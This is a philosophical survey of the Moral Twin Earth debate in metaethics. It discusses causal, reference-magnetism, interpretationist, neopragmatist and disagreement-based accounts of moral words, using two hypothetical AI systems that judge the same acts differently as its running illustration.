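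The pebble-sorters' standard has almost nothing in common with human morality, so it is easy to deny that they disagree with us. A and B are a harder case, since people argue about both wellbeing and consent when they discuss what doctors may do. Dogramaci's *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (2021) extends the view to communities closer to our own and argues that a large benefit of the view is that it avoids a moral lottery. Suppose ten communities hold incompatible moral views, and none has any special reason to think its own judgment is better. At most one can be right, so each has at best a 1-in-10 chance. Street's evolutionary argument would put us in a much bigger lottery, in which our rivals are all the beings we might have evolved into. But there is a lottery only if the rivals contradict one another. If each community has its own moral concept, which is true of the things the community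 typically applies it to, all ten can be right.

Dogramaci denies that this is relativism. The form of relativism he rejects holds that when we say what a person has reason to do, we are talking partly about that person's own values. A relativist of this kind must say that the Roman emperor Caligula, if his values were cruel but perfectly coherent, would have no reason to stop torturing people. On Dogramaci's view, a community's values help determine which concept its word expresses, but the concept is not about those values. Similarly, the truth of the sentence "Snow is white" depends partly on what its words mean in English, but the sentence is about snow, not English. So our claim that Caligula has no reason to torture people is true whatever he values.

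On Dogramaci's account, an Aztec who says that priests may cut out a victim's heart and an ancient Egyptian who says they may not could both be right. Members of one community can still disagree, because they defer to the community's shared use of a word. A racist congressman, for example, does not have a private concept that makes his opinions true. Dogramaci admits that it is hard to say where one moral community ends and another begins, and whether A and B disagree depends on this. If both systems use the moral words of the English speakers around them, they share a concept, and one of them is mistaken about the doctor.

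Someone might worry that our moral concepts are a matter of luck, since we could have ended up with a word like "good" that applied to infanticide. Dogramaci replies that when we ask which concepts are the *right* ones, we are using our own word "right", and its content settles the answer. He accepts the label "complacent" for this reply. The reply shows that the other concept's existence doesn't imply that we are mistaken about infanticide. But B could defend its standard to A in the same way, so the reply can't help anyone choose between their standards.

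### What the view costs

Realists who take this line still have to explain why so many philosophers sense a disagreement between us and the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, examines two explanations from critics who accept the unwelcome result that there is none. Some critics think readers fail to appreciate hidden details of the case, while others think the intuition merely reflects limits on what readers know. Rubin argues that neither explanation undermines the thought experiment.

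A reader might miss a detail and picture the twins as slightly misguided people who would eventually come round to our view, although the story rules that out. But filling in the details can also strengthen the impression of disagreement. Rubin points out that the twins may feel guilt and shame when they do what they call "wrong". He also argues that the thought experiment is compatible with limits on what a moral word can apply to. Perhaps a moral word must relate to harms and benefits, but people with a deontological morality can care about those too.

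Philosophers usually trust readers' judgment that "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and on Putnam's Twin Earth, though readers know no more about the language of Twin Earth than about that of Moral Twin Earth. Defenders of this view who appeal to readers' limitations therefore need some reason to think that readers go wrong only about the moral words. One possible reason is that we nearly always argue about morality with people who speak our language, so out of habit we may assume that speakers share a subject even in a story where they don't. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it does not by itself show that the intuition of disagreement is mistaken.

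Translating B's verdicts for A also shows a drawback of this view. If the two systems' words refer to different properties, an accurate translator would replace B's "wrong" with "overrides consent". A could then accept all 1,000 of B's verdicts without changing any of its own, even in the 100 cases where their verdicts had seemed opposite. But a doctor who asked both systems whether to vaccinate the next unwilling patient might still get incompatible advice.

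### The problem inside one mind

So far the realist has had to explain away a disagreement between two parties. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, constructs examples with only one party. In one, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows of two planets you might come from. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates people's moral concepts, and after millennia of thoughtful debate they have settled on consequentialism. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates people's moral concepts, and they have settled on deontology. The nurse asks whether it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge if his body would stop a runaway trolley and save five people, and you answer that it clearly would be.

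The nurse then tells you that investigators have traced your spaceship to C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled the parts of your brain that make moral judgments. If "right" refers to whatever regulates its use in your community, you should now conclude that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks the discovery plainly does not settle whether pushing him is right. By contrast, if you had said that water was H2O, and then learned that your brain was damaged and that XYZ regulated the word "water" in your community, you would accept that water is XYZ.

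The astronaut is not arguing with anyone, so it doesn't help the realist to say that people on the two planets talk past each other. It might help to say that the astronaut has learned what is *morally* right but doesn't care much about morality. Sinhababu replies that the astronaut would still be giving up the moral belief too quickly. For readers who are happy to push the man, Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with a planet where "right" applies to killing strangers. Learning that you came from there would not make you think that killing strangers was right.

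In another of his examples, people on a planet much like ours come to fear that racism, sexism and class prejudice will prove the strongest influences on moral language over its whole history. On a simple causal theory, racism would then be right. Boyd can say more in reply, because he requires at least some speakers to be good at finding out about the property that regulates a word, and much racist thinking rests on factual errors. But this requirement may not be enough, since people can be very good at finding out who belongs to which class and could use "right" accordingly.

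Hambly (2024), in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, asks instead what happens to one person's reasoning. The argument starts from a case of Paul Boghossian's in which Peter is moved from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without noticing. Boghossian argues that on the usual theories Peter ends up with two "water" concepts that he cannot tell apart. Peter looks at a lake and thinks it contains water, then remembers a lake on Earth and thinks it contained water too. When he concludes that both lakes contain water, he commits a fallacy, because "water" has changed its meaning between the premises.

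In Hambly's example, Simon moves from Earth to a planet where "ought" plays the same part in deliberation, advice and criticism, but a different property regulates its use. He thinks that James, whom he has met there, did what he ought to do, and he remembers that John, back on Earth, also did what he ought to do. He concludes that each has done what he ought to do at least once. If causal theories are right about "ought", Simon has committed Peter's fallacy. Hambly finds it highly plausible that Simon has not, and infers that "ought" keeps the same content throughout.

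A critic could object that Simon, unlike Peter, would notice the people around him using the word differently. Hambly answers that we also meet people on Earth who apply "ought" differently, and we seldom conclude that they have a different concept. Simon might conclude this if the differences were massive, but they don't need to be, since people on the other planet might just care less than we do about looking after their own interests. A realist could also say that both words refer to one especially natural property. This would save Simon's reasoning, but the realist would have to give up the view that people on the two planets talk past each other.

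### One system before and after further training

Suppose A's developers train it further until its verdicts match B's, which changes 100 of its verdicts on the 1,000 acts. A no longer condemns the man who spent his savings on a hobby that made him miserable, and it now condemns the doctor. Either A has changed its mind about what is wrong, or it has begun to use "wrong" for a different property.

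If A now uses "wrong" in a new sense, its old and new verdicts are all true, but it can no longer safely combine them. Suppose it finds "the man acted wrongly" in its old records, adds its new verdict that the doctor acted wrongly, and concludes that both acted wrongly. The conclusion is false in the old sense, because the doctor did not lower wellbeing, and false in the new sense, because the man overrode nobody's consent. If A notices the conflict and says its old verdict on the man was a mistake, that is false too, because the verdict was true in the old sense.

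If A has changed its mind, its word "wrong" has referred to the same property all along. A's reasoning about the man and the doctor is then valid, though at least one premise may be false, and its claim to have corrected a mistake may be true. People usually describe someone who gives up one moral theory for another as having changed their mind.

Boyd's theory does not predict an instant switch, because regulation is a tendency over time. Dogramaci describes a similar delay for someone whom kidnappers turn overnight into a brain in a vat. At first most of the victim's beliefs about the new surroundings are false, but eventually they become true. A's verdict that the doctor acted wrongly might likewise start out as a false claim about wellbeing and turn into a true one about consent, although neither the verdict nor anything about the doctor had changed. We might accept this for "water", but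 it is hard to believe that finding out whether the doctor acted wrongly requires knowing how long ago the training took place.

The realist can say that whether A has changed its mind or changed the subject depends on how the training worked. If the developers gave A arguments and examples that it could already recognise as evidence against its old verdicts, then one property may have regulated its use of the word throughout, and A has changed its mind. If they just rewarded it for new labels, and could as easily have rewarded it for any others, it is more plausible that A has changed the subject. Even then, the comparison with Simon depends on what A does with the word. If A only sorts records into two piles, the realist can easily accept that "wrong" now names a different pile. That is much harder to accept if A also uses the word to decide what to recommend, and checks its old advice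 for mistakes.

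## The view that both words refer to the same property

If A changed its mind during its further training, rather than changing the subject, "wrong" must have referred to the same property before and after. A naturalist also needs A's and B's words to refer to the same property in order to say that the two systems disagree in the ordinary way, so that at least one of them is mistaken about the doctor. The pattern of acts each system calls wrong can't by itself determine that property, because the patterns differ. The proposal philosophers have discussed most starts from the properties themselves.

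### Properties that are easier to refer to

Suppose someone has only added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they equally fit a function that matches addition below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. Saul Kripke used this example to ask what makes "plus" stand for addition. David Lewis answered in 1983 that a word refers to whichever candidate best balances fit with the word's use and naturalness. Natural properties and functions, unlike gerrymandered ones, mark real similarities in the world and have short definitions in basic terms. Both functions fit the person's use of "plus" equally well, so the word refers to addition, which is more natural.

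Lewis calls a property "natural" if it marks a real division in the world, whereas naturalists call a property "natural" if science could study it. Science could study the property of lowering someone's wellbeing on a Tuesday, but nobody would think it marks a real division in the world. Many philosophers therefore call Lewis's natural properties *elite*. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, illustrates the contrast with soccer. Whether a striker is off-side depends only on where the players are, not on what the referee thinks or prefers, but people invented the category to play a game. Electrons seem to form a category that people didn't invent.

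The view that elite properties are easier to refer to is called *reference magnetism*. Mark van Roojen applied it to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson later worked it out in more detail. An invented calculation shows how it could give A and B one referent. Give each candidate property a score for each system:

$$\text{score} = \text{fit} - w \times \text{length}$$

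Fit is the share of the system's 1,000 verdicts that would be true if "wrong" stood for that property. Length is the number of basic terms in the property's definition, and $w$ is the weight given to eliteness. Suppose lowering wellbeing and overriding consent each have length 4, while a third property, M, has length 1 but fits neither system's verdicts especially well.

| Candidate | Length | Fit with A | Fit with B | Scores at w = 0.06 (A, B) | Scores at w = 0.02 (A, B) |
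|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering wellbeing | 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.92, 0.82 |
| Overriding consent | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.92 |
| M | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.79, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.82 |

At w = 0.06, M has the best score for both systems, so "wrong" refers to M for both. At w = 0.02, each system's word refers to the property that system tracks, so they again talk past each other. From 0.05 to about 0.053, A's word refers to M while B's still refers to overriding consent.

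If both words refer to M, A has made 150 mistakes and B has made 160, for a total of 310. Exactly one of them is mistaken about each of the 100 acts on which they differ, so the other 210 mistakes come from 105 acts on which they agree and are both wrong. This view settles who is right about the doctor, but it also implies that the systems share 105 errors that neither has any reason to suspect.

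### Why "wrong" would be steadier than "water"

Magnetism allows the referent of "water" to change with the surroundings, as it should. The word refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth because the two are about equally elite, each fits the local use, and nothing more elite is close to both. "Clear, drinkable liquid" covers both but is a loose category of little use to a chemist.

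Dunaway and McPherson think a realist should use one theory to explain both this and the steadiness of moral words. On their account, the difference depends on how elite a property is compared with its neighbours. If one moral property is far more elite than its neighbours, communities can apply "wrong" in quite different ways and still refer to it. For readers wary of elite moral properties, they offer a fallback that explains why moral words *seem* so steady without claiming that they are.

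A general theory must use the same weight w for every word, which limits how large w can be. Suppose the definition of "off-side" has length 8 and fits referees' use perfectly, while a simpler property, such as being ahead of the ball, has length 1 and fits 85% of their calls. At w = 0.06 the simpler property scores higher, 0.79 to 0.52, so the theory implies that referees are mistaken about what off-side is. At w = 0.02 "off-side" keeps its proper referent, by 0.84 to 0.83, but then A and B also keep their separate referents.

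A supporter can reply that being ahead of the ball doesn't fit referees' use of the word at all, because that use includes deferring to a rulebook. Moral words have no agreed rulebook, so they can more easily refer to something simple. This seems right, but it means that fit must depend on the reasons A and B give as well as on their verdicts. If A always defends its verdicts by citing wellbeing, M's fit with A's use is lower than 0.85.

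Horgan and Timmons can also still apply their recipe by moving the two communities further apart. If M fitted only 70% of B's verdicts, it would score 0.64 for B even at the higher weight, below the 0.76 for overriding consent. The two communities' moral words would again refer to different properties, although A and B would seem to disagree at least as much as before. Magnetism makes the reference of moral words more stable, but only when the two moral outlooks are similar enough.

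### A preference for simple moral theories

David Mokriski argues that if moral words refer to a highly elite property, and elite properties are simple, then a moral theory is more likely to be true if it is simple. Some naturalists won't welcome this consequence. It favours theories with one basic standard, such as utilitarianism and contractualism (which judges acts by principles that people could reasonably agree to). It counts against the views of pluralists, who think there are several independent moral considerations, and particularists, who doubt that general principles capture morality at all.

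The toy calculation shows this effect if we leave out M and suppose that lowering wellbeing has a definition of length 2 rather than 4. At w = 0.06, lowering wellbeing now scores 0.78 for B, while overriding consent still scores 0.76. B's word therefore refers to lowering wellbeing, and B is mistaken in all 100 cases in which it differs from A, including the doctor's. We reach this result by finding that one definition is shorter than we thought, without learning anything new about the doctor or the patient.

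This need not refute magnetism. Väyrynen argues in a separate paper that several positions in metaethics, including some about the reference of normative words, commit their holders to views about what is right and wrong, even though philosophers widely treat the two subjects as independent. Scientists also prefer simple theories, but simple theories in science have a record of successful prediction, and it is hard to say what the equivalent record would be in ethics. Someone who thinks that keeping promises and relieving suffering are separate basic duties can fairly ask why the simplicity of a rival theory should count against their view.

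A naturalist also has to say what makes a property elite. The length of its definition cannot settle this, because length depends on the vocabulary. In a language with one basic word for overriding consent, B's property would have a definition of length 1. So the magnetist needs some fact independent of our interests to make one vocabulary better than the others. Dasgupta argues that normativity is part of what objectivity is, and that this normativity does not reduce to natural facts. If that is true of what makes being an electron more elite than being off-side, a naturalist who relies on elite properties relies on the kind of non-natural fact that naturalism was meant to avoid.

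Dasgupta does not believe in such facts, and so concludes that there is no objectivity either. A naturalist can reject an earlier step in this argument by saying that elite properties are simply those that account for real similarities and causal powers. Electric charge very plausibly qualifies, but the claim is ambitious for a moral property, since the naturalist must show that it accounts for much more than closely similar properties do.

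### Where further inquiry leads

Boyd's theory may allow a reply that doesn't need elite properties. Väyrynen bases this reply on Boyd's requirement that some speakers be good at finding out about the property a word refers to. Communities whose views would converge pose no problem for Boyd, so Horgan and Timmons need communities whose views would never converge, for reasons other than bias or bad luck. Väyrynen asks what those reasons could be.

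A difference in the role of "good" can't explain why one community is mistaken, because the intuition that the two communities share a subject depends heavily on the word having the same role in both. Too many false starting beliefs are also a doubtful explanation. The people of Earth have never come across XYZ, whereas both moral communities have plenty of contact with both properties, since many acts have both. We should therefore expect their starting beliefs to overlap a good deal. If one community's beliefs were nevertheless so false that sound reasoning could not correct them, it would no longer be clear that the community was talking about goodness.

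The remaining possibility is that one community reasons by unreliable methods. That community may then be successfully investigating something else, which Väyrynen, borrowing a referee's example, calls "quoodness". Whatever explains the failure to converge, the intuition that the two words share a referent becomes uncertain, and the Moral Twin Earth argument depends on that intuition being clear.

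Another referee suggested a case that seems to escape the argument and that applies to A and B. Suppose neither system at first recognised all of the 300 acts with both features as wrong, but both gradually came to do so. Each has become better at finding something out, so each might satisfy Boyd's requirement, yet they still give opposite verdicts on the same 100 acts. Väyrynen answers that at least one of them is still failing to approach the truth about those acts, so this is another failure to converge and raises the same questions.

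Väyrynen adds that the systems agree less than they seem to, even about the 300 acts. A would say that any one of these acts would still have been wrong if it had overridden consent without lowering wellbeing, and B would say that it would not. These are themselves moral claims, so the systems differ over every one of the 300 acts even though their verdicts match. Väyrynen finds it most natural to treat such differences as a conflict between two theories of one property.

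I think Horgan and Timmons have a good answer to the main argument. That argument measures both communities against "moral goodness", as if there were one property that both words either track or fail to track. But on Boyd's theory, when we use that phrase, it refers to whatever regulates *our* use. The twins may satisfy the requirement for their own property, starting with mostly true beliefs about it and steadily learning more. Horgan and Timmons stipulated that neither community need be reasoning badly, and many readers still sense a disagreement.

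Väyrynen's argument therefore works best against someone whose intuition fades once the details are filled in. It also gives A and B a shared referent only if they would converge.

### What the word is for

A and B could call different acts wrong and still use the word for the same purpose. Each might refuse to recommend acts it calls wrong, warn people against them, and treat the verdict as settling what to do. Matti Eklund calls the thesis that two words with the same normative role thereby have the same reference *referential normativity*. McPherson, in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, describes this role as roughly "downstream", meaning that it concerns what follows from applying the word rather than the evidence that leads someone to apply it.

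The thesis is attractive because it would allow modern humans and intelligent spiders to contradict each other about what is right, however little their standards had in common, as Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) point out in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*. Eklund stays neutral on whether the thesis is true, but he thinks that realists who believe reality itself favours certain ways of acting have no other good way to deal with the possibility of rival normative concepts.

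Ralph Wedgwood's model of how a word's job could determine its referent resembles a familiar account of logical words. From "P and Q" we may infer P and infer Q, and from P and Q taken separately we may infer "P and Q". "And" stands for the only way of combining two claims that makes all these inferences valid. Practical words might have rules too. If the rule for "wrong" is to avoid whatever one judges to be wrong, the word could stand for the property that makes it correct to avoid an act. A and B both follow this rule, so their words would have the same referent.

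Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that a word's role should count for so much. They imagine a glutton whose life revolves around pizza. The words "is pizza" guide his deliberation, feelings and choices, yet they refer to flat bread with tomato sauce and cheese, not to whatever deserves such devotion. The moral case may be different. If the glutton lost his appetite, he would still call the same things pizza, whereas someone on Moral Twin Earth whose motives changed might also change which acts she called "right". But whether a particular speaker would do so is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between A and B.

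To test the thesis in the case most favorable to it, they invent a word, "N", with a single rule: a speaker may accept that an act is N only if the speaker has, or goes on to have, a certain pattern of motives, choices and emotions towards it. The rule doesn't limit which acts are N. A sadist could apply the word only to acts of wanton cruelty, and someone else could apply it at random.

An interpretation of "N" should help explain how people reason with the word and set a standard for when they are mistaken. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that the reasoning is easier to explain if "N" merely expresses the speaker's motives and feelings, since that is all its users have in common. A standard of correctness must have some basis in what speakers were doing. John Dalton was wrong to think that atoms were indivisible, but we can say that he was referring to atoms because his experiments dealt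 with real chemical structures. Democritus had a similar theory but no such experiments, so it would be arbitrary to insist that he meant atoms rather than molecules. The rule for "N" provides even less basis for choosing a referent, so any property we chose would be arbitrary.

Wedgwood's comparison with "and" needs a further assumption to meet this objection. The rules for "and" are enough to fix its meaning because which inferences preserve truth does not depend on anyone's choices. The rule for "wrong" picks out a property only if there is already a fact about which acts it is correct to avoid, and A and B disagree about which acts those are. A non-naturalist can treat such facts as basic, though Dasgupta would deny that there are any. A naturalist has to say which natural facts they are, and the word's role does not help identify them.

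### The most reasonable interpretation

Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, builds facts about what is reasonable into the theory of reference. The theory starts from *radical interpretation*, the idea that a person's thoughts are about whatever would make the best overall sense of that person, given their evidence and behaviour. Williams uses a "substantive" version, in which making sense of someone takes more than finding them consistent. A man who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason may be consistent, but an interpretation that attributes an understandable aim to him is better.

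A might call it wrong for the man to have spent his savings on a hobby that made him miserable, and blame him for it. If A's word means "lowers wellbeing", its belief is true but its blame is odd, since people do not normally deserve blame for making themselves unhappy with their own money. If the word means "morally wrong", the belief may be false, but the blame makes sense, because people do deserve blame for acting wrongly without an excuse. So if A had a respectable reason for its belief, A is more reasonable on the second interpretation. The same reasoning applies when B blames the doctor. Both words then refer to moral wrongness, whatever that turns out to be.

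This explanation needs the moral premise that wrongness is what makes blame appropriate, and Williams openly includes such first-order assumptions in the account. The account avoids some of the trouble with elite properties because the property that makes blame appropriate could be complicated, and so it doesn't inherently favor simple moral theories. It can also explain why the reference of "water" is less stable. Drinking XYZ when thirsty is just as sensible as drinking H2O, so the way people on Twin Earth respond to what they call "water" would give an interpreter no reason to think they meant H2O.

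Horgan and Timmons could object to Williams's theory, as they did to Copp's, that it uses one normative notion to fix the reference of another. This does not make the theory circular, because facts about what is reasonable might fix what a word refers to whether or not anyone knows them. But Horgan and Timmons could then imagine a planet where a different property guides the use of "reasonable" and interpreters assign different referents to everyone's moral words. Williams explains why "wrong" has a stable referent by assuming that there is one real standard of reasonableness. Someone who doubts that there is one standard of wrongness will probably doubt this too.

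Like expressivism, the account works only if A's verdicts affect what A does. If they don't, the interpreter has no reaction to make sense of, and the obvious reading of A's moral word is "lowers wellbeing."

### Steady reference without a magnet

Joshua Gert offers a rival explanation of why the reference of moral words seems so stable. The reference of "water" varies with a community's surroundings, and that of "red" varies with how the community is disposed to apply it rather than "orange" or "purple". The reference of words like "immoral" seems to vary in neither way, at least within broad limits. Magnetists explain this contrast by how elite the available properties are. Gert explains it through *neopragmatism*, which extends Blackburn and Gibbard's expressivism from ethics to all of language. Neopragmatists explain how even words like "rock" and "tree" work by what people do with them,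 without appealing to reference.

Talk about reference is then another practice to explain. When we say that the twins' "wrong" refers to wrongness, we are, roughly, accepting it as a translation of our own word, and whether a translation is acceptable depends on what we use the word for. We use "water" to keep track of a substance, so it matters which substance is in the lakes. We use "red" to get other people to pick out the same things, so it matters how they sort them. We use "wrong" largely to deal with people whose standards of conduct differ from ours, and the word would be useless for that purpose if we translated it so that people with different standards were always talking about different subjects.

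A neopragmatist can therefore say that A and B both refer to wrongness, and that one of them is mistaken about the doctor, without finding a property like M or predicting that the systems will converge. A naturalist realist will object that this explains only why we would *say* that the words share a referent, not what makes it true that they do. On Gert's approach, there is no further question about what makes it true, and the two sides differ mainly over whether there is one.

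If the neopragmatist explanation works, the steadiness of moral words is much weaker evidence for an elite moral property, because we could expect that steadiness whether or not such a property exists. But naturalists can't simply adopt the explanation. It allows us to translate B's "wrong" as "wrong", but it leaves open whether wrongness is the lowering of wellbeing, the overriding of consent, some other natural property, or not a natural property at all.

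## The view that the words refer to different properties but the disagreement is real

A naturalist who cannot find one property that both systems' words refer to can still deny that disagreement requires a shared property. On this view, "wrong" refers to lowering wellbeing when A uses it and to overriding consent when B uses it, so both verdicts on the secret vaccination are true. The two systems still disagree, but not about anything their words literally state.

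People often disagree while saying things that are both true. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) imagine one person saying that there is one proton in a helium nucleus and another replying that there are two. On a familiar account of number words, "there is one" literally means that there is at least one, so both sentences are true. The speakers disagree because the first believes, and conveys, that there is exactly one. Plunkett and Sundell conclude that people who disagree must accept things that cannot rationally be accepted together, such as conflicting beliefs or plans, but need not state them or even know of each other.

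So the naturalist has to find something other than the literal content of their verdicts on which A and B conflict. There are many candidates, which Finlay illustrates in *Disagreement Lost and Found* with a Tintin story about a hotel detective who looks for one missing dog and comes back with seventeen.

To compare the main candidates, suppose a second patient refuses the vaccine and the hospital asks A and B what to do. Both systems know that secretly vaccinating this patient would override consent but would not lower anyone's wellbeing. A says it would not be wrong and recommends it, while B says it would be wrong and advises against it.

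### Opposed attitudes to one act

Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in attitude from disagreement in belief. Cody, who wants coffee, and Sally, who wants beer, disagree in attitude. Stevenson also thought that expressing attitudes was part of what moral words mean. In 2010 Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay used the distinction without adopting that theory of meaning. On their view, a speaker who makes a moral claim describes an act by the speaker's own standard and, by making the claim, also *conveys* an attitude to the act. Similarly, a dinner guest who says "it's cold in here" describes the room and conveys a wish for someone to shut the window.

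On this view, when B says the vaccination would be wrong, B is stating that it would override consent and expressing opposition to it. A is stating that the vaccination would not lower wellbeing and expressing support for it. Both statements can be true together, but A and B have conflicting attitudes toward the vaccination.

One test of whether two attitudes conflict is whether a single person could rationally have both. Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, reports Teresa Marques's objection that someone who intends both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette has conflicting intentions, but two people who each have one of these intentions need not disagree. A better test is whether events could satisfy both attitudes. A's and B's attitudes conflict by this test, because the hospital cannot both vaccinate the second patient and leave them alone.

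The first patient's case is less clear, because A called that vaccination "not wrong" without recommending it. On the attitude account, as on expressivism, the two systems disagree there only if A's verdict conveys more than a lack of opposition.

A and B both call 300 of the acts wrong. If their words refer to different properties, they are not saying the same thing about these acts, yet it seems natural to say that they agree. Finlay calls this the problem of lost agreement and points out that philosophers have mostly overlooked it. The attitude account handles this problem well. On this account, A and B agree about each of these acts because they both oppose it.

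The main objection concerns the word "false". When two colleagues are choosing a restaurant and one says "I like Mexican food", the other cannot sensibly reply "that's false, I like Thai". But B could reply "that's false" to A's claim that the vaccination would not be wrong. If both exchanges are just conflicts of attitude, it is puzzling that "false" fits only one.

Björnsson and Finlay originally suggested that someone who replies "that's false" is rejecting what the other party's sentence would mean by the responder's own standard. B would be denying that the vaccination respects consent. Finlay no longer thinks this is enough, because it would also let someone answer "I prefer that we have Mexican" with "that's false", meaning that they prefer something else. He now adds that speakers often don't realise their moral words vary in what they refer to. Everyone knows that who "I" refers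 to depends on the speaker, but even philosophers dispute whether "ought" varies, so people naturally assume that they are contradicting each other.

This is plausible for ordinary speakers. It also implies that once A and B learn what their words refer to, "false" should begin to sound odd to them, although their opposition would remain. Horgan and Timmons would probably expect "false" to sound as natural as before.

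Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, suggests being a realist about moral judgments and an expressivist only about "the last ought before action". B might reason that the vaccination would override consent, that it would therefore be wrong, and that the hospital therefore ought not to do it. On Merli's proposal, the claim that it would be wrong describes the act, and only the final "ought" expresses something like a decision. The two systems conflict at this last step, where A reaches the opposite decision.

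The proposal lets the naturalist say that "wrong" is an ordinary descriptive word. But suppose A still calls the vaccination "not wrong" and advises against it because a hospital rule forbids it. A and B now agree on what ought to be done, all things considered, yet they still seem to disagree about whether the vaccination would be wrong. A defender of the proposal could answer that they make different plans for a hospital without that rule. This answer seems right, but it means that an investigator needs to know what each system would advise in many hypothetical situations, not just this one.

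### A dispute about how to use "wrong"

Some disputes seem to be about a thing but are about how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell borrow an example from Peter Ludlow, who heard a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. One side used "athlete" for some animals as well as people, and the other only for people. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that each side said something true in its own sense of the word and, by using it that way, pressed others to do the same. They call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

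Such a dispute can matter a great deal. People admire and reward those they call athletes, so what they mean by "athlete" affects whom they admire and reward. In a more serious example from Plunkett and Sundell, two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to punish someone or get information. The other follows a former US Justice Department practice, which required pain as severe as that of organ failure or death. They could avoid the argument by using two words, but neither would want to, because so much depends on what people call "torture".

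A and B could be negotiating in the same way. Suppose the hospital forbids anything its advisers call "wrong". When B calls the vaccination wrong, it presses the hospital to use the word for overriding consent, while A presses the hospital to use it for lowering wellbeing. On this account, each system must have a stake in how others use the word, or at least tend to promote its own use, but neither has to feel anything about the patient. A system that would readily adopt any definition a user proposed would not be negotiating.

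One objection is that A and B seem to have disagreed before they had any contact. Plunkett and Sundell consider the same objection about Bob, who comes from Earth, and Chris, who comes from Moral Twin Earth. They reply that even before the two meet, Bob and Chris have incompatible views about which concept should guide how people treat others and what they hold them responsible for. Once they meet, they can also argue about what a moral word should mean.

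Finlay thinks the account still gets the topic wrong. He mentions utilitarians who oppose using their own principles in ordinary conversation because they expect better results if people talk in other terms. A might likewise calculate that people would be happier if everyone used "wrong" for overriding consent. A would then agree with B about the word, and perhaps even about which concept should guide most people, but still recommend the vaccination. So their disagreement about the patient cannot simply be a disagreement about the word.

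Defenders could say instead that A and B disagree about which moral standard to accept. But a standard covers many acts. When A condemns the man who spent his savings on a hobby and B condemns the doctor, each conveys commitment to its own standard, so on this version their verdicts would disagree even though they are about different people doing different things. This version also makes it hard to explain how A and B agree about the 300 acts, since their standards still differ. Finlay concludes that defenders will have to bring in attitudes to particular acts, which will leave them with an attitude account under a misleading name.

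Another problem is that if A and B disagree about how people should use "wrong", they might also use "should" differently. A might say that people should use whichever concept promotes the most wellbeing, and B that they should use whichever concept everyone would consent to. If each is right in its own sense of "should", the disagreement disappears again. Björkholm makes this objection to several accounts of this kind. Finlay adds that explaining the dispute over "should" as another dispute about words looks very unattractive, while explaining it by attitudes raises the question of why attitudes couldn't have explained the dispute over "wrong" in the first place.

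Plunkett and Sundell allow that one way of using a word can be objectively better. In a biology class, a botanist who calls tomatoes fruit has a better case than a chef who doesn't, because the botanist's sense groups things that belong together in nature. There might also be a fact about which moral concept should guide action, in which case A or B could be mistaken about it. But a naturalist would then have to explain what "should" refers to in stating that fact. Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge that the case is more complicated when the two planets differ over what people ought to do all things considered, not only over what is moral.

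### Competing proposals in a conversation

Khoo and Knobe treat an assertion as a proposal to change the context of a conversation, meaning what the speakers jointly take for granted and any standards they are using. If Nate tells Halley that the capital of Delaware is Dover, he proposes that they both take this for granted from then on. If she says that it isn't, she proposes that they take the opposite for granted. On this account, two people disagree when they propose incompatible changes to the context.

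Two speakers can make incompatible proposals about what to take for granted even when their statements are compatible. Suppose Cody says that John ate some of the cookies, and Sally replies that he ate all of them. Both statements are true if John ate all of them. But Cody's remark suggests that some were left, so he is proposing that they both take that for granted, while Sally is proposing that they take for granted that none were left.

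For moral words, the context includes a set of norms by which the speakers judge acts, and conversations often leave it unsettled which norms these are. Suppose A and B are talking about the second patient, and that there are two ways to settle the norms. On one, $c_W$, they forbid acts that lower wellbeing. On the other, $c_C$, they forbid acts that override consent. The conversation starts with both possibilities open, so $S = \{c_W, c_C\}$. Calling the vaccination wrong or not wrong is a proposal to rule one of them out:

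$$S[\text{wrong}] = \{c_C\} \qquad S[\text{not wrong}] = \{c_W\}$$

Khoo and Knobe call two proposals incompatible when only an empty context already fits both. Here $\{c_C\}$ fits B's proposal and $\{c_W\}$ fits A's, but only the empty set fits both, so A and B disagree.

If neither gives way, the norms stay unsettled, so the claim that the vaccination would be wrong is neither true nor false, and the same goes for its denial. This differs from the supposition that "wrong" already refers to one property for A and another for B. Khoo and Knobe can also describe a case closer to that supposition, in which A and B first speak in separate conversations. If A's users all accept A's norms, A's verdict is true in their conversation. B might then overhear it and object, and if A's proposal carries over into the new conversation, it conflicts with B's.

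The account applies most directly to parties who are talking to each other, and A and B weren't talking when they judged the 1,000 acts. Khoo and Knobe suggest that people who aren't talking might still disagree if one is disposed to reject what the other says. This kind of disagreement could be one-sided. In their example, Sue has a false belief about Jim's last name but would accept whatever he told her, so he disagrees with her but she doesn't disagree with him. Likewise, if A dropped its verdict whenever anyone objected and B kept its own, B would disagree with A but not vice versa.

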